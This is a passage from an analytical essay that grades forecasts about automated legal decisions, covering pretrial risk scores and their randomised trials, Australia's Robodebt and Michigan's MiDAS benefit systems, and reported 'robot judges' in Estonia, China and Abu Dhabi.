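In a 2013 article, Daniel Katz, who later led the study of two centuries of decisions, told lawyers to prepare for a "data driven future" in which quantitative prediction would play a growing part in their work. The forecast counts as met, because Stillwell and Harrington report that lawyers increasingly use language models to forecast how litigation will end. However, Katz gave no date or amount, so any growth would have met it. Growth was slow at first, and as late as 2023 Medvedeva and McBride wrote that systems for predicting judgments were not widely used.

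Katz and colleagues also expected that some blend of experts, crowds and algorithms would probably predict best for "a wide class" of problems, but that is too vague to score. Martin and colleagues wrote only that their model, or a better one, "may" benefit lawyers and clients, which can't be scored either.

Aletras and colleagues said they did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers. Nothing in their results contradicts this, but it can't be scored as a prediction because they gave no time frame. The headlines about robot judges wrongly described a program that had already run, so they were not forecasts.

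Loevinger's 1961 forecast that nobody would predict decisions with reasonable accuracy is the hardest to grade. Programs that use only information from before the decision have mostly been right between 60% and 75% of the time. In his defense, always guessing the same outcome would have been nearly as accurate in several of the courts studied.

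## Risk scores for bail and sentencing: promised gains and measured effects

Unlike the programs tested on the Supreme Court and the Strasbourg court, which predict judges' decisions, a pretrial risk score predicts a defendant's behaviour, mainly whether he will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. American judges make this prediction soon after an arrest, when they decide whether to release someone on a promise to return, require cash bail or keep him in jail. It is a small part of legal judgment, but researchers can measure it. They have forecast how much a machine would improve these decisions and checked what happened when judges received scores.

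### What goes into a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-known risk scores. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions provide it to judges. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. They do not include race or gender.

The PSA adds up points for these facts, much as Kort added up weights for the facts of a right-to-counsel case. Its builders set the points using data on past defendants, and a fixed scale converts the total into a score from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest).

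The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives one score for a defendant's risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its own laws and policies, turns these into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, but the judge is free to ignore it.

One way to measure a tool's accuracy is to compare pairs of defendants, one who got into trouble after release and one who didn't, and count how often the first had the higher risk score. Guessing would be right half the time. A systematic review that Dyevre cites found that six pretrial tools, including the PSA, were right between 64% and 73% of the time.

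### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019). But among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were more likely to have been labelled high-risk. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

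Both findings can be true. Suppose the police rearrest 40 of 100 defendants in one group and 30 of 100 in another, and that in both groups, 60% of people labeled high-risk and 20% of people labeled low-risk are rearrested. The tool must label 50 people in the first group high-risk and 25 in the second. Of the 60 people in the first group who are not rearrested, 20 (33%) were labeled high-risk. In the second group, 10 of the 70 people who are not rearrested (14%) were labeled high-risk.

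Except in highly unusual cases, no tool can equalise both error rates and the predictive value of its scores across groups with different rearrest rates. ProPublica was right that black defendants who were not rearrested were more often rated high risk than white defendants who were not rearrested. Northpointe was also right that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Neither finding shows whether judges would treat black defendants better or worse without the score. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because it depends partly on where the police look.

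### The New York simulation

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) produced the best-known estimate of what better predictions could achieve. They trained a model on New York bail cases and simulated letting it decide whom to release. If it had jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. According to Dyevre, "crime" here mostly meant failure to appear in court.

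The main difficulty was that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can't assume that he would have behaved like a released defendant with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something the record leaves out, such as a gang tattoo.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The two judges see similar defendants, so the researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is known, and use the model to select ten of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 miss court, its selections were better than the strict judge's. The researchers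 could not make this comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they tried a range of assumptions about them.

The judges' apparent mistakes followed a pattern. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Even a model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, perhaps because it was more consistent. The main model also reduced racial disparities in the simulation.

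Some of these "mistakes" might have been deliberate, if judges cared about something besides risk. The team chose bail partly because the law limited what judges could consider, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model decide where judges made such mistakes improved the results, but whether it helped to let the model make every decision depended on how one weighs jailing against misconduct.

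### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made a pretrial score mandatory in 2011, explicitly to reduce its jail population, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, The Intercept (2020) reports, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. A comparison over time can't fully separate the effect of the scores from other changes, but the gain probably would not have faded like this if judges had found the scores very useful.

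The scores may not have caused all of the initial change. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations changed but the predictions given to judges stayed the same. The new recommendations affected judges' decisions even though they contained no new information about a defendant's risk.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines, mainly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off for a recommended alternative to jail with offenders just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.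 Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders covered by the risk score with those who weren't, before and after Virginia adopted it. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for people with low scores balanced longer ones for people with high scores. If the scores had helped judges identify risky people, this shift should have reduced reoffending, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

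Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may understand the risk but think he is less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies, including the New York simulation, mistook some choices like this for prediction errors. This objection is weaker for bail, where blame is not supposed to matter, but they expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers there too.

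Reformers would not have gotten everything they wanted even if judges had always followed the risk scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* simulates full compliance, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses that simulation. In the simulation, incarceration fell, but reoffending rose slightly and young defendants' sentences became longer relative to older defendants'.

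### Two randomised trials

The best evidence comes from experiments that gave judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases and withheld it in others. The first ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang et al., 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). This was as good as random assignment because nobody could choose a defendant's case number.

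*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sums up the final results. The court commissioners who set bail moved modestly towards the recommendations when they had the PSA. For defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, for example, they allowed release on a promise in 45% of cases with the PSA and 58% without it. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group engaged in new criminal activity, against 27% in the other group, a difference probably due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't detectably change either.

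Imai and colleagues analyse 9,855 cases from the second trial, which took place in four Utah counties. The table compares these with interim data on 1,891 Dane County cases from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The percentages are totals calculated from figures in the two papers.

| Share of cases | Dane, PSA withheld | Dane, PSA given | Utah, PSA withheld | Utah, PSA given |
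|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended no cash bail | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge required no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In Dane County, commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) 75.5% of the time when they had seen it and about 70% of the time when they hadn't, so the PSA accounts for only about 6 percentage points of the agreement. In Utah, judges who had the PSA still departed from its recommendation in more than half of cases, nearly always by requiring cash bail when it recommended release.

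The PSA recommended release about equally often in both places, but Dane County's commissioners required no cash in three-quarters of cases, while Utah's judges did so in fewer than a quarter. Utah's judges decide from a paper file, without a hearing or a defence lawyer, which may be part of the reason. Whether defendants had to post cash depended far more on the court than on whether the judge had the score.

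The increase of about 5 percentage points in Utah is too large to be chance. The paper's figures imply that roughly 16% of defendants were rearrested without the PSA and 17% with it, a gap that could easily be chance. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how bad one thinks it is to demand cash from people who would have behaved anyway. Imai and colleagues find that the worse one thinks this is, the stronger the case generally becomes for giving judges the PSA.

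### Why the gains did not appear

Judges ignored much of the advice, but following it more often would not have improved decisions in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the PSA alone would have made worse decisions than the commissioners did, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A large language model they tested also did worse than the commissioners.

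Danser and colleagues give two likely reasons for the lack of results. First, the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail seemed to have little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not another. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have achieved little. The New York simulation didn't face this limit because it compared release with jail, which prevents defendants from missing court.

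A 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre describes, covered 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges or with aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of misconduct. Requiring all judges to follow the algorithm would therefore prevent some good overrides as well as bad ones.

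Judges also have personal reasons to be cautious. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. A low score might protect a judge who wants to be lenient. This may be why sentences for sex offenders fell in Virginia after the state adopted a risk score that could only recommend longer sentences.

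The wider evidence is a little more favourable. A 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre concludes that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

Supporters of the New York simulation can fairly object that nobody has tried its approach in practice. Most courts use simple point scores, and Dyevre could find only one working criminal-risk tool that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Machine learning might separate defendants by risk more accurately than the PSA, but studies have produced conflicting results on whether it beats older methods at this task. Even a more accurate model would only advise judges, who have other aims.

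### Scoring the forecast

The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% can't be tested against real outcomes because they describe what would happen if a model made the release decisions, and no court has let one do so. They also came with no date for when this would happen. The underlying claim that a model could predict misconduct better than many New York judges has held up fairly well in Rambachan's reanalysis.

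Reformers who gave risk scores to judges expected the advice alone to improve results. In Dane County, a trial with a set end date tested this expectation. Officials hoped the scores would reduce new crime, missed court dates, jail time or racial disparities, but the trial found no reduction in any of them. If their hope counts as a forecast, it is marked "not met".

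## Automated decisions on welfare benefits

When the Dane County trial began in 2017, computers in some welfare agencies were already issuing decisions that people had to obey unless they appealed, whereas judges could ignore a risk score. A benefits agency does much of what a judge does. It finds out what somebody earned, applies a statute and issues a result it can enforce. It does this in bulk, without anyone having to sue.

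### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how it worked. Benefits depended on recipients' income in each fortnight, which they had to report. The tax office held employers' figures, usually for a whole year. Robodebt spread those figures evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, it sent a letter asking for an explanation. Without an adequate one, it treated the averages as the person's actual income, calculated a debt and demanded payment.

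This could go wrong for a single fruit picker who earns $1,600 a fortnight from July to December and nothing from January to June. For the 13 fortnights without earnings, she claims Newstart, which was then the main unemployment benefit, and correctly reports that she earned nothing. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* gives her maximum rate from September 2017 as $538.80 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar she earns between $104 and $254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. If the rates stay the same and no waiting period applies, she is entitled to the full amount every fortnight she claims.

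Her employer reports that she earned $20,800 and gives the whole year as her period of work. Robodebt then does the following:

1. It divides $20,800 by 26, which gives $800 a fortnight.
2. It applies the income test to $800, which reduces her benefit by $75.00 plus $327.60, or $402.60.
3. It multiplies $402.60 by the 13 fortnights in which she claimed, which gives a debt of $5,233.80.
4. It may add a 10% penalty, which brings the total to $5,757.18.

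She owes nothing. The arithmetic is right, but she did not earn $800 in any of the fortnights when she claimed.

Unstable incomes were common. Peter Whiteford, who analysed payment data for the later royal commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income through the year. The figure for people on youth payments was under 3%. Deanna Amato, whose case eventually ended the scheme, had worked full-time for half the financial year and claimed a student payment for the other half.

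### Proving a debt wrong

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer reviewed the file and could ask the employer what the recipient had earned and when. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three years with as little staff involvement as possible, according to the royal commission's report, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. A fruit picker whose farm had closed might have had no way to do so.

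The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the scheme in 2017 for shifting "complex fact finding and data entry functions" onto individuals, as The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported. But he concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it continued for another two and a half years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

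People could appeal Robodebt decisions. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had ruled about 29 times that income averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed these rulings nor stopped averaging, so they did little to help people who hadn't challenged their own debts.

### The cost of Robodebt

After Amato took her case to the Federal Court, the government accepted in November 2019 that her debt was invalid, because the averages could not establish that she owed the money. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, and officials later recalculated their debts from payslips, but the government had no lawful basis for demanding money on averages alone.

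The Australian government promised to refund what it had collected under Robodebt, and in November 2020 it agreed to pay a further $112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", though he saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found such evidence. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not comply with the law, and the next year's proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence.

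The new evidence led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It is worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Most eligible claimants can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which may take until mid-2028. Relatives of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt can also claim.

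SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure appears to add the withdrawn debts to the two settlements. If so, about $1 billion of it is money that the government demanded but never received. The government had forecast that the package containing Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. That forecast is still marked "not met".

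### MiDAS and unemployment fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS searched for discrepancies, such as earnings that an employer had reported and the claimant hadn't. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't answer within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

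Fraud was harder to judge than the question in Robodebt because it depends on what the claimant intended. A mismatch between two records or an unanswered letter is weak evidence of an intention to deceive. Government Technology reported that Michigan's penalty for fraud was four times the money at issue, the highest in the country, and that the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. A law professor told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send one person five or six notices about the same claim and then issue a fraud finding for each, so the number of findings overstates the number of people accused.

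MiDAS produced 53,633 fraud findings in under two years. The state then reviewed them in stages.

| Findings reviewed | Number reviewed | Number reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement (to May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 48% |
| All fraud penalties that nobody had appealed (to August 2017) | over 62,000 | about 44,000 | about 70% |

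The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from WKAR (2017). The well-known 93% figure applies only to findings made without any employee involvement.

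The second row shows that errors were common even with a human in the loop. Findings with staff involvement were reversed much less often, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but nearly half were still wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones. Employees who start from the computer's averages will often repeat its mistake.

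Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 but kept using MiDAS with human checks. A 2017 federal court settlement made those changes binding, and the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle that case.

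### Why tax assessment causes less trouble

Computers also decide what people owe in tax, usually without much controversy. Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue income tax assessments that no official has seen. The employer reports the year's wages electronically and the taxpayer files a return. A program checks the return for signs of error, calculates the tax and sends out the assessment. Taxpayers can explain anything unusual in a free-text box, which sends the return to an official. The tax office must also pick some returns at random for an official to check in full. Anyone who disagrees with an assessment has a month to object.

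Automated decisions on welfare benefits are similar to tax software and other programs built from statutes, because the law is settled before the program runs. Australia's income test was also settled, but Robodebt's designers replaced its clear rule about fortnightly income with a different one because they had annual data.

Reliable data therefore matters at least as much as a clear rule, and data that is reliable for one purpose can be useless for another. A tax office needs the fruit picker's annual earnings of $20,800 to calculate her income tax, but that figure doesn't show whether she was out of work in March.

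The German system also makes mistakes fairly easy to correct, since the taxpayer can explain before the decision and usually has last year's records. Robodebt also let people respond first, but many had to reconstruct their earnings from years before. Few objections don't necessarily mean that a system is accurate, because people may not notice small errors or may not think them worth an objection, though they tend to notice large errors in their tax bills.

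### Legal limits

Australian law already allowed the department to make social security decisions by computer, so automation alone did not make Robodebt unlawful. The government lost because it lacked adequate evidence for the debts, and it would have had the same problem if an official had sent the demands by hand.

The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way to seek review. It wanted agencies to explain in plain language how their systems work and to make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit these systems. Services Australia, the department's successor, says the government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

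Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for welfare because a legislature can use it to let an agency automate benefit decisions.

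Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what counts as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company producing credit scores was itself making automated decisions if lenders relied heavily on the scores. By the same reasoning, an agency probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces.

Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows an agency to fully automate a decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for evaluation. A program could grant a permit that depends on age and residence, but not one that depends on whether the applicant is "reliable". Separate provisions for tax and social security allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

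A ban on automating discretion might not have stopped Robodebt, since working out a benefit from a known income takes very little discretion. Another German rule addresses the problem more directly by requiring agencies that use automated decisions to consider relevant facts a person supplies, even if the program would not have looked for them.

### What the forecasters missed

Almost none of the early forecasters discussed so far predicted this. Loevinger, Lawlor, D'Amato and van den Herik wrote about lawsuits and judges. Harris expected computers to handle routine cases, but he meant cases in court. Berman and Hafner looked closely at benefits agencies but ruled out automated housing allowances.

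Some lawmakers seem to have taken the possibility more seriously. France's 1978 data protection law prohibited courts from basing decisions about people's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, and prohibited agencies and companies from relying on such a profile alone. Although the law wasn't a forecast, the legislature deserves some credit for considering agencies as well as judges.

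The clearest forecast to include agencies came in 2016, when Matthew and Jean-Gabriel Castel predicted, in an article that Policy Options quotes, that AI would do "most of the routine or 'dull' work" of justices of the peace, small claims courts, and administrative boards and tribunals. By the time they wrote, Michigan had already started and stopped its automated fraud findings, and Robodebt was running. Their prediction can't be scored yet, because it has no firm date and people still do most of that work.

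People who said that machines would never replace judges could be right about courts and still underestimate how many legal decisions machines would make elsewhere, partly because they assumed that adoption would follow capability. Enthusiasts and sceptics mostly argued about whether a computer could ever reason well enough to be trusted with a case. Robodebt did not reason at all and could not determine what anyone had earned in a given fortnight, but the department adopted it because it was cheap and promised large savings.

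D'Amato had suggested that computers start with questions where an occasional mistake would do little harm, such as which court should hear a case. Australia and Michigan instead started with decisions about people who were poor or out of work, many of whom could not afford to pay a false debt while they contested it.

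## Governments and the announced robot judge: Estonia, China, Abu Dhabi and India

In March 2019, the American magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. Estonia never built one, but the story spread around the world, and the country became a standard example of handing judging over to AI. Similar stories followed about China and Abu Dhabi, whose courts use AI but not to replace judges.

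### A robot judge for claims under €7,000

Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* summarised the magazine's report at the time. Justice ministry officials had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a system that would analyse the documents and decide claims of less than €7,000. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a human judge. A pilot on contract disputes would probably start later in 2019. The two remarks Legal Cheek quotes from Velsberg are much vaguer and don't mention judges. He wanted the government "to be as lean as possible" and thought AI would help it manage with fewer employees.

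Writers stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. Two weeks later, Vasdani (2019), in *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court*, described the system to Canadian lawyers. Her headline presented the plan as settled, but her text still explained how the system would work "in concept". Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* reported the expected pilot as complete, saying that Estonia had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019. It also said that someone with a $5,000 claim could expect to see a lawyer or a judge almost anywhere except Estonia.

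The story also reached law journals, where it contributed to a debate about whether AI judges were coming. The Estonian judge Kai Härmand reports in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023) that she searched Google for "robot judge" in January 2023 and got 58.9 million results. The count had fallen to 36.5 million by March, so it is a very rough measure of interest.

Nearly three years after the *Wired* article, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called it misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and wrote that the public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition". *Wired* may have misunderstood what it heard, or officials may have talked more freely in 2019 than the ministry later wanted to admit.

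The part about ambition seems a little too strong. In February 2020 Chief Justice Villu Kõve said that AI might resolve some standard matters "from beginning to end", with people involved only if there was a dispute or an appeal. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, quotes the remark. But he was only declining to rule the idea out, which falls far short of commissioning a robot judge.

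### What Estonia had instead

Estonia already had a fast, mostly automatic procedure for collecting undisputed debts, dating from 2006. A creditor owed up to €8,000 applies online, and one department of the Pärnu County Court handles applications from the whole country. Software prepares a payment order from the information the parties supply, and court staff check that the court has jurisdiction and that the papers have reached the debtor. The creditor can then enforce the order like a judgment. According to the ministry's 2022 statement, the documents the system generates don't need a signature, and about half of all civil cases went through this department.

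When *Wired* described a robot judge as a plan, Estonian courts had already been using computers to help produce enforceable orders for thirteen years, without any AI. The payment order procedure can be this automatic because it is meant for debtors who have no serious objection, so it leaves out most of what a judge does. The contractor in the tile case could apply for a payment order, but his customer would object, and a judge would have to hear the dispute about the leaking pipe in ordinary proceedings.

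Even undisputed debts turned out to need some judgment. Estonian courts must check whether a consumer lender lent responsibly, but the payment-order procedure gives them no evidence for doing so. The courts therefore agreed to stop processing these claims for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. "We're just creating more debtors," Härmand told the broadcaster. Like Robodebt, the procedure efficiently turned unchecked claims into debts, but here the courts themselves noticed the problem. Külli Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, counts 31,120 payment-order cases in 2025, 34.3% fewer than in 2024. The decision on consumer loans may explain much of the fall.

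As of March 2026, Estonian courts used AI mainly for support tasks. One program, Salme, transcribes hearings with a reported accuracy of about 92%, and clerks correct the result. Another, Krat, removes personal details from judgments before publication. Under the courts' plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would also analyse evidence, manage simpler procedures and draft decisions in standardised cases, but judges would keep final responsibility. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by Margit Lauri for the ministry, lists "initial judgment drafts" under the next step. If this happens, AI will prepare judgments for people to approve, which is much less than *Wired* reported.

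### The judge on the screen in Hangzhou

The story of China's robot judge began in December 2019, when officials showed journalists the Hangzhou Internet Court, which has handled online shopping, copyright and similar disputes since 2017. The parties appeared by video, and a black-robed figure on the screen asked whether the defendant objected to a piece of evidence. Officials explained that human judges monitor the proceedings and make the major rulings. The news agency AFP included all of this in its report, published by Courthouse News, but opened the report with the words "Artificial-intelligence judges".

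China's state broadcaster, CGTN, used the same phrase in its headline *AI judges via chat app* (2019). The Indian outlet Republic World's *China plans digitized courts, AI judges and verdicts via chat app* (2019) presented the demonstration as an official plan. Harvard International Review then reported that China's highest court had revealed it was using an AI judge. It also described Hangzhou's internet court as a private, voluntary service similar to mediation, although the court is part of the state court system.

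The case numbers were also misreported. AFP reported that the internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou had together accepted 118,764 cases and concluded 88,401. A separate "mobile court" on the messaging service WeChat had handled more than 3 million cases or other procedures, which could include filing a document. Net Group, an IT company writing in the Estonian courts' yearbook, attributed all 3 million to the internet courts and falsely stated that artificial intelligence runs the hearings there.

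### What Chinese courts use

Chinese courts had experimented with sentencing software long before the Hangzhou demonstration. In 2006 a district court in Zichuan, in Shandong province, began using a program to help set criminal sentences. Ji (2021), in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, recalls that the bold idea amazed foreign lawyers and journalists but also made them afraid of judgments by mouse click. The court's president wanted software to restrain judges in rural, mountainous areas, who he thought were often poorly trained and abused their discretion.

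Later systems are more elaborate than the Latent Damage System, which drew on one law professor. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025) describes Shanghai's 206 System, which checks whether required evidence is in the file, identifies legal issues and recommends sentences. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecutors and police advised about 300 staff at the company iFlyTek on the legal standards.

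The high court in Jiangsu province has a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file, compares it with the judge's sentence, and issues a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold. Suppose the platform predicts 20 months, the judge decides on 30, and the threshold is 30%. If the platform measures the gap as a share of its prediction, the gap is 50%, which triggers a warning.

The high court in Hainan province has software that extracts the main facts of a case and drafts the judgment. The Blavatnik survey reports that writing a judgment now takes 70% less time there, and that the court produces judgments in less than half the time overall. These figures measure speed, so they would improve even if judges approved bad drafts without reading them.

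None of these systems has authority to decide a case. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022) states that "AI shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances. AI output is only for reference, the person who decides remains responsible, and judges may refuse to use AI. The foreign claim that China has AI judges therefore contradicts both the court's express policy and what officials told AFP.

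The same document makes the judge's freedom look less secure than this suggests. It encourages courts to develop warnings about deviation and lists them under "judicial management", next to tools for detecting irregularities and corruption. A judge can reject a recommended sentence, but that is harder if her superiors may ask about the warning, so the software may still strongly influence her judgment. Ji saw this danger. He supported sentencing software as an aid but expected endless trouble if courts required judges to base their decisions on it.

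Official policy has not changed since. In April 2025 Deng Xiuming, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, told chief justices from other countries that Chinese courts were using AI to speed up their development, according to China Daily's *Deng Xiuming addresses SCO chief justices meeting on AI application in judiciary* (2025). The court's president, Zhang Jun, was more cautious in his March 2026 report to the national legislature, saying that development should be steady and prudent, that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

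### Abu Dhabi's platform

On 28 July 2026 the Emirati state news agency reported that Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department had held "coordination meetings" about a new AI platform. The platform would support judicial and legal decisions "under full human supervision and validation", according to the agency's text in Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department to implement world's first AI judicial platform* (2026). The first phase was due in September (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026*, 2026).

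That same day Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who heads the department, announced the platform's launch and called it "a new global achievement", according to LexisNexis. The law firm HSF Kramer told clients that the UAE had launched it on 28 July, but on that date officials were still discussing how to introduce it.

Technology sites made the platform sound more independent than it was. *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* (Erin, 2026), on the Russian site iXBT, said its purpose was to make judicial decisions, though under human supervision, and dated its start a year too late. Titarenko's *Феміда на алгоритмах*, on the Ukrainian site Gagadget, has a page title that refers to an "AI judge in Abu Dhabi", and the link to the site's German version contains the German words for "AI instead of judges".

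The first phase began on 28 September. It gives prosecutors and criminal courts a "Judicial Assistant" for certain types of case, according to Aletihad's *"قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026). The assistant analyses the case, recommends a decision and drafts a judgment that cites legislation and earlier rulings. The recommendation does not bind the prosecutor or judge, who makes the final decision. The value of this safeguard will depend on how often prosecutors and judges change the drafts.

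This is still a significant step, because the assistant covers criminal cases, which D'Amato thought courts should not start with, and recommends an outcome as well as summarising the file. The claim that it is the first of its kind in the world is doubtful, since Shanghai's system already recommended sentences. The claim probably depends on what "integrated" means.

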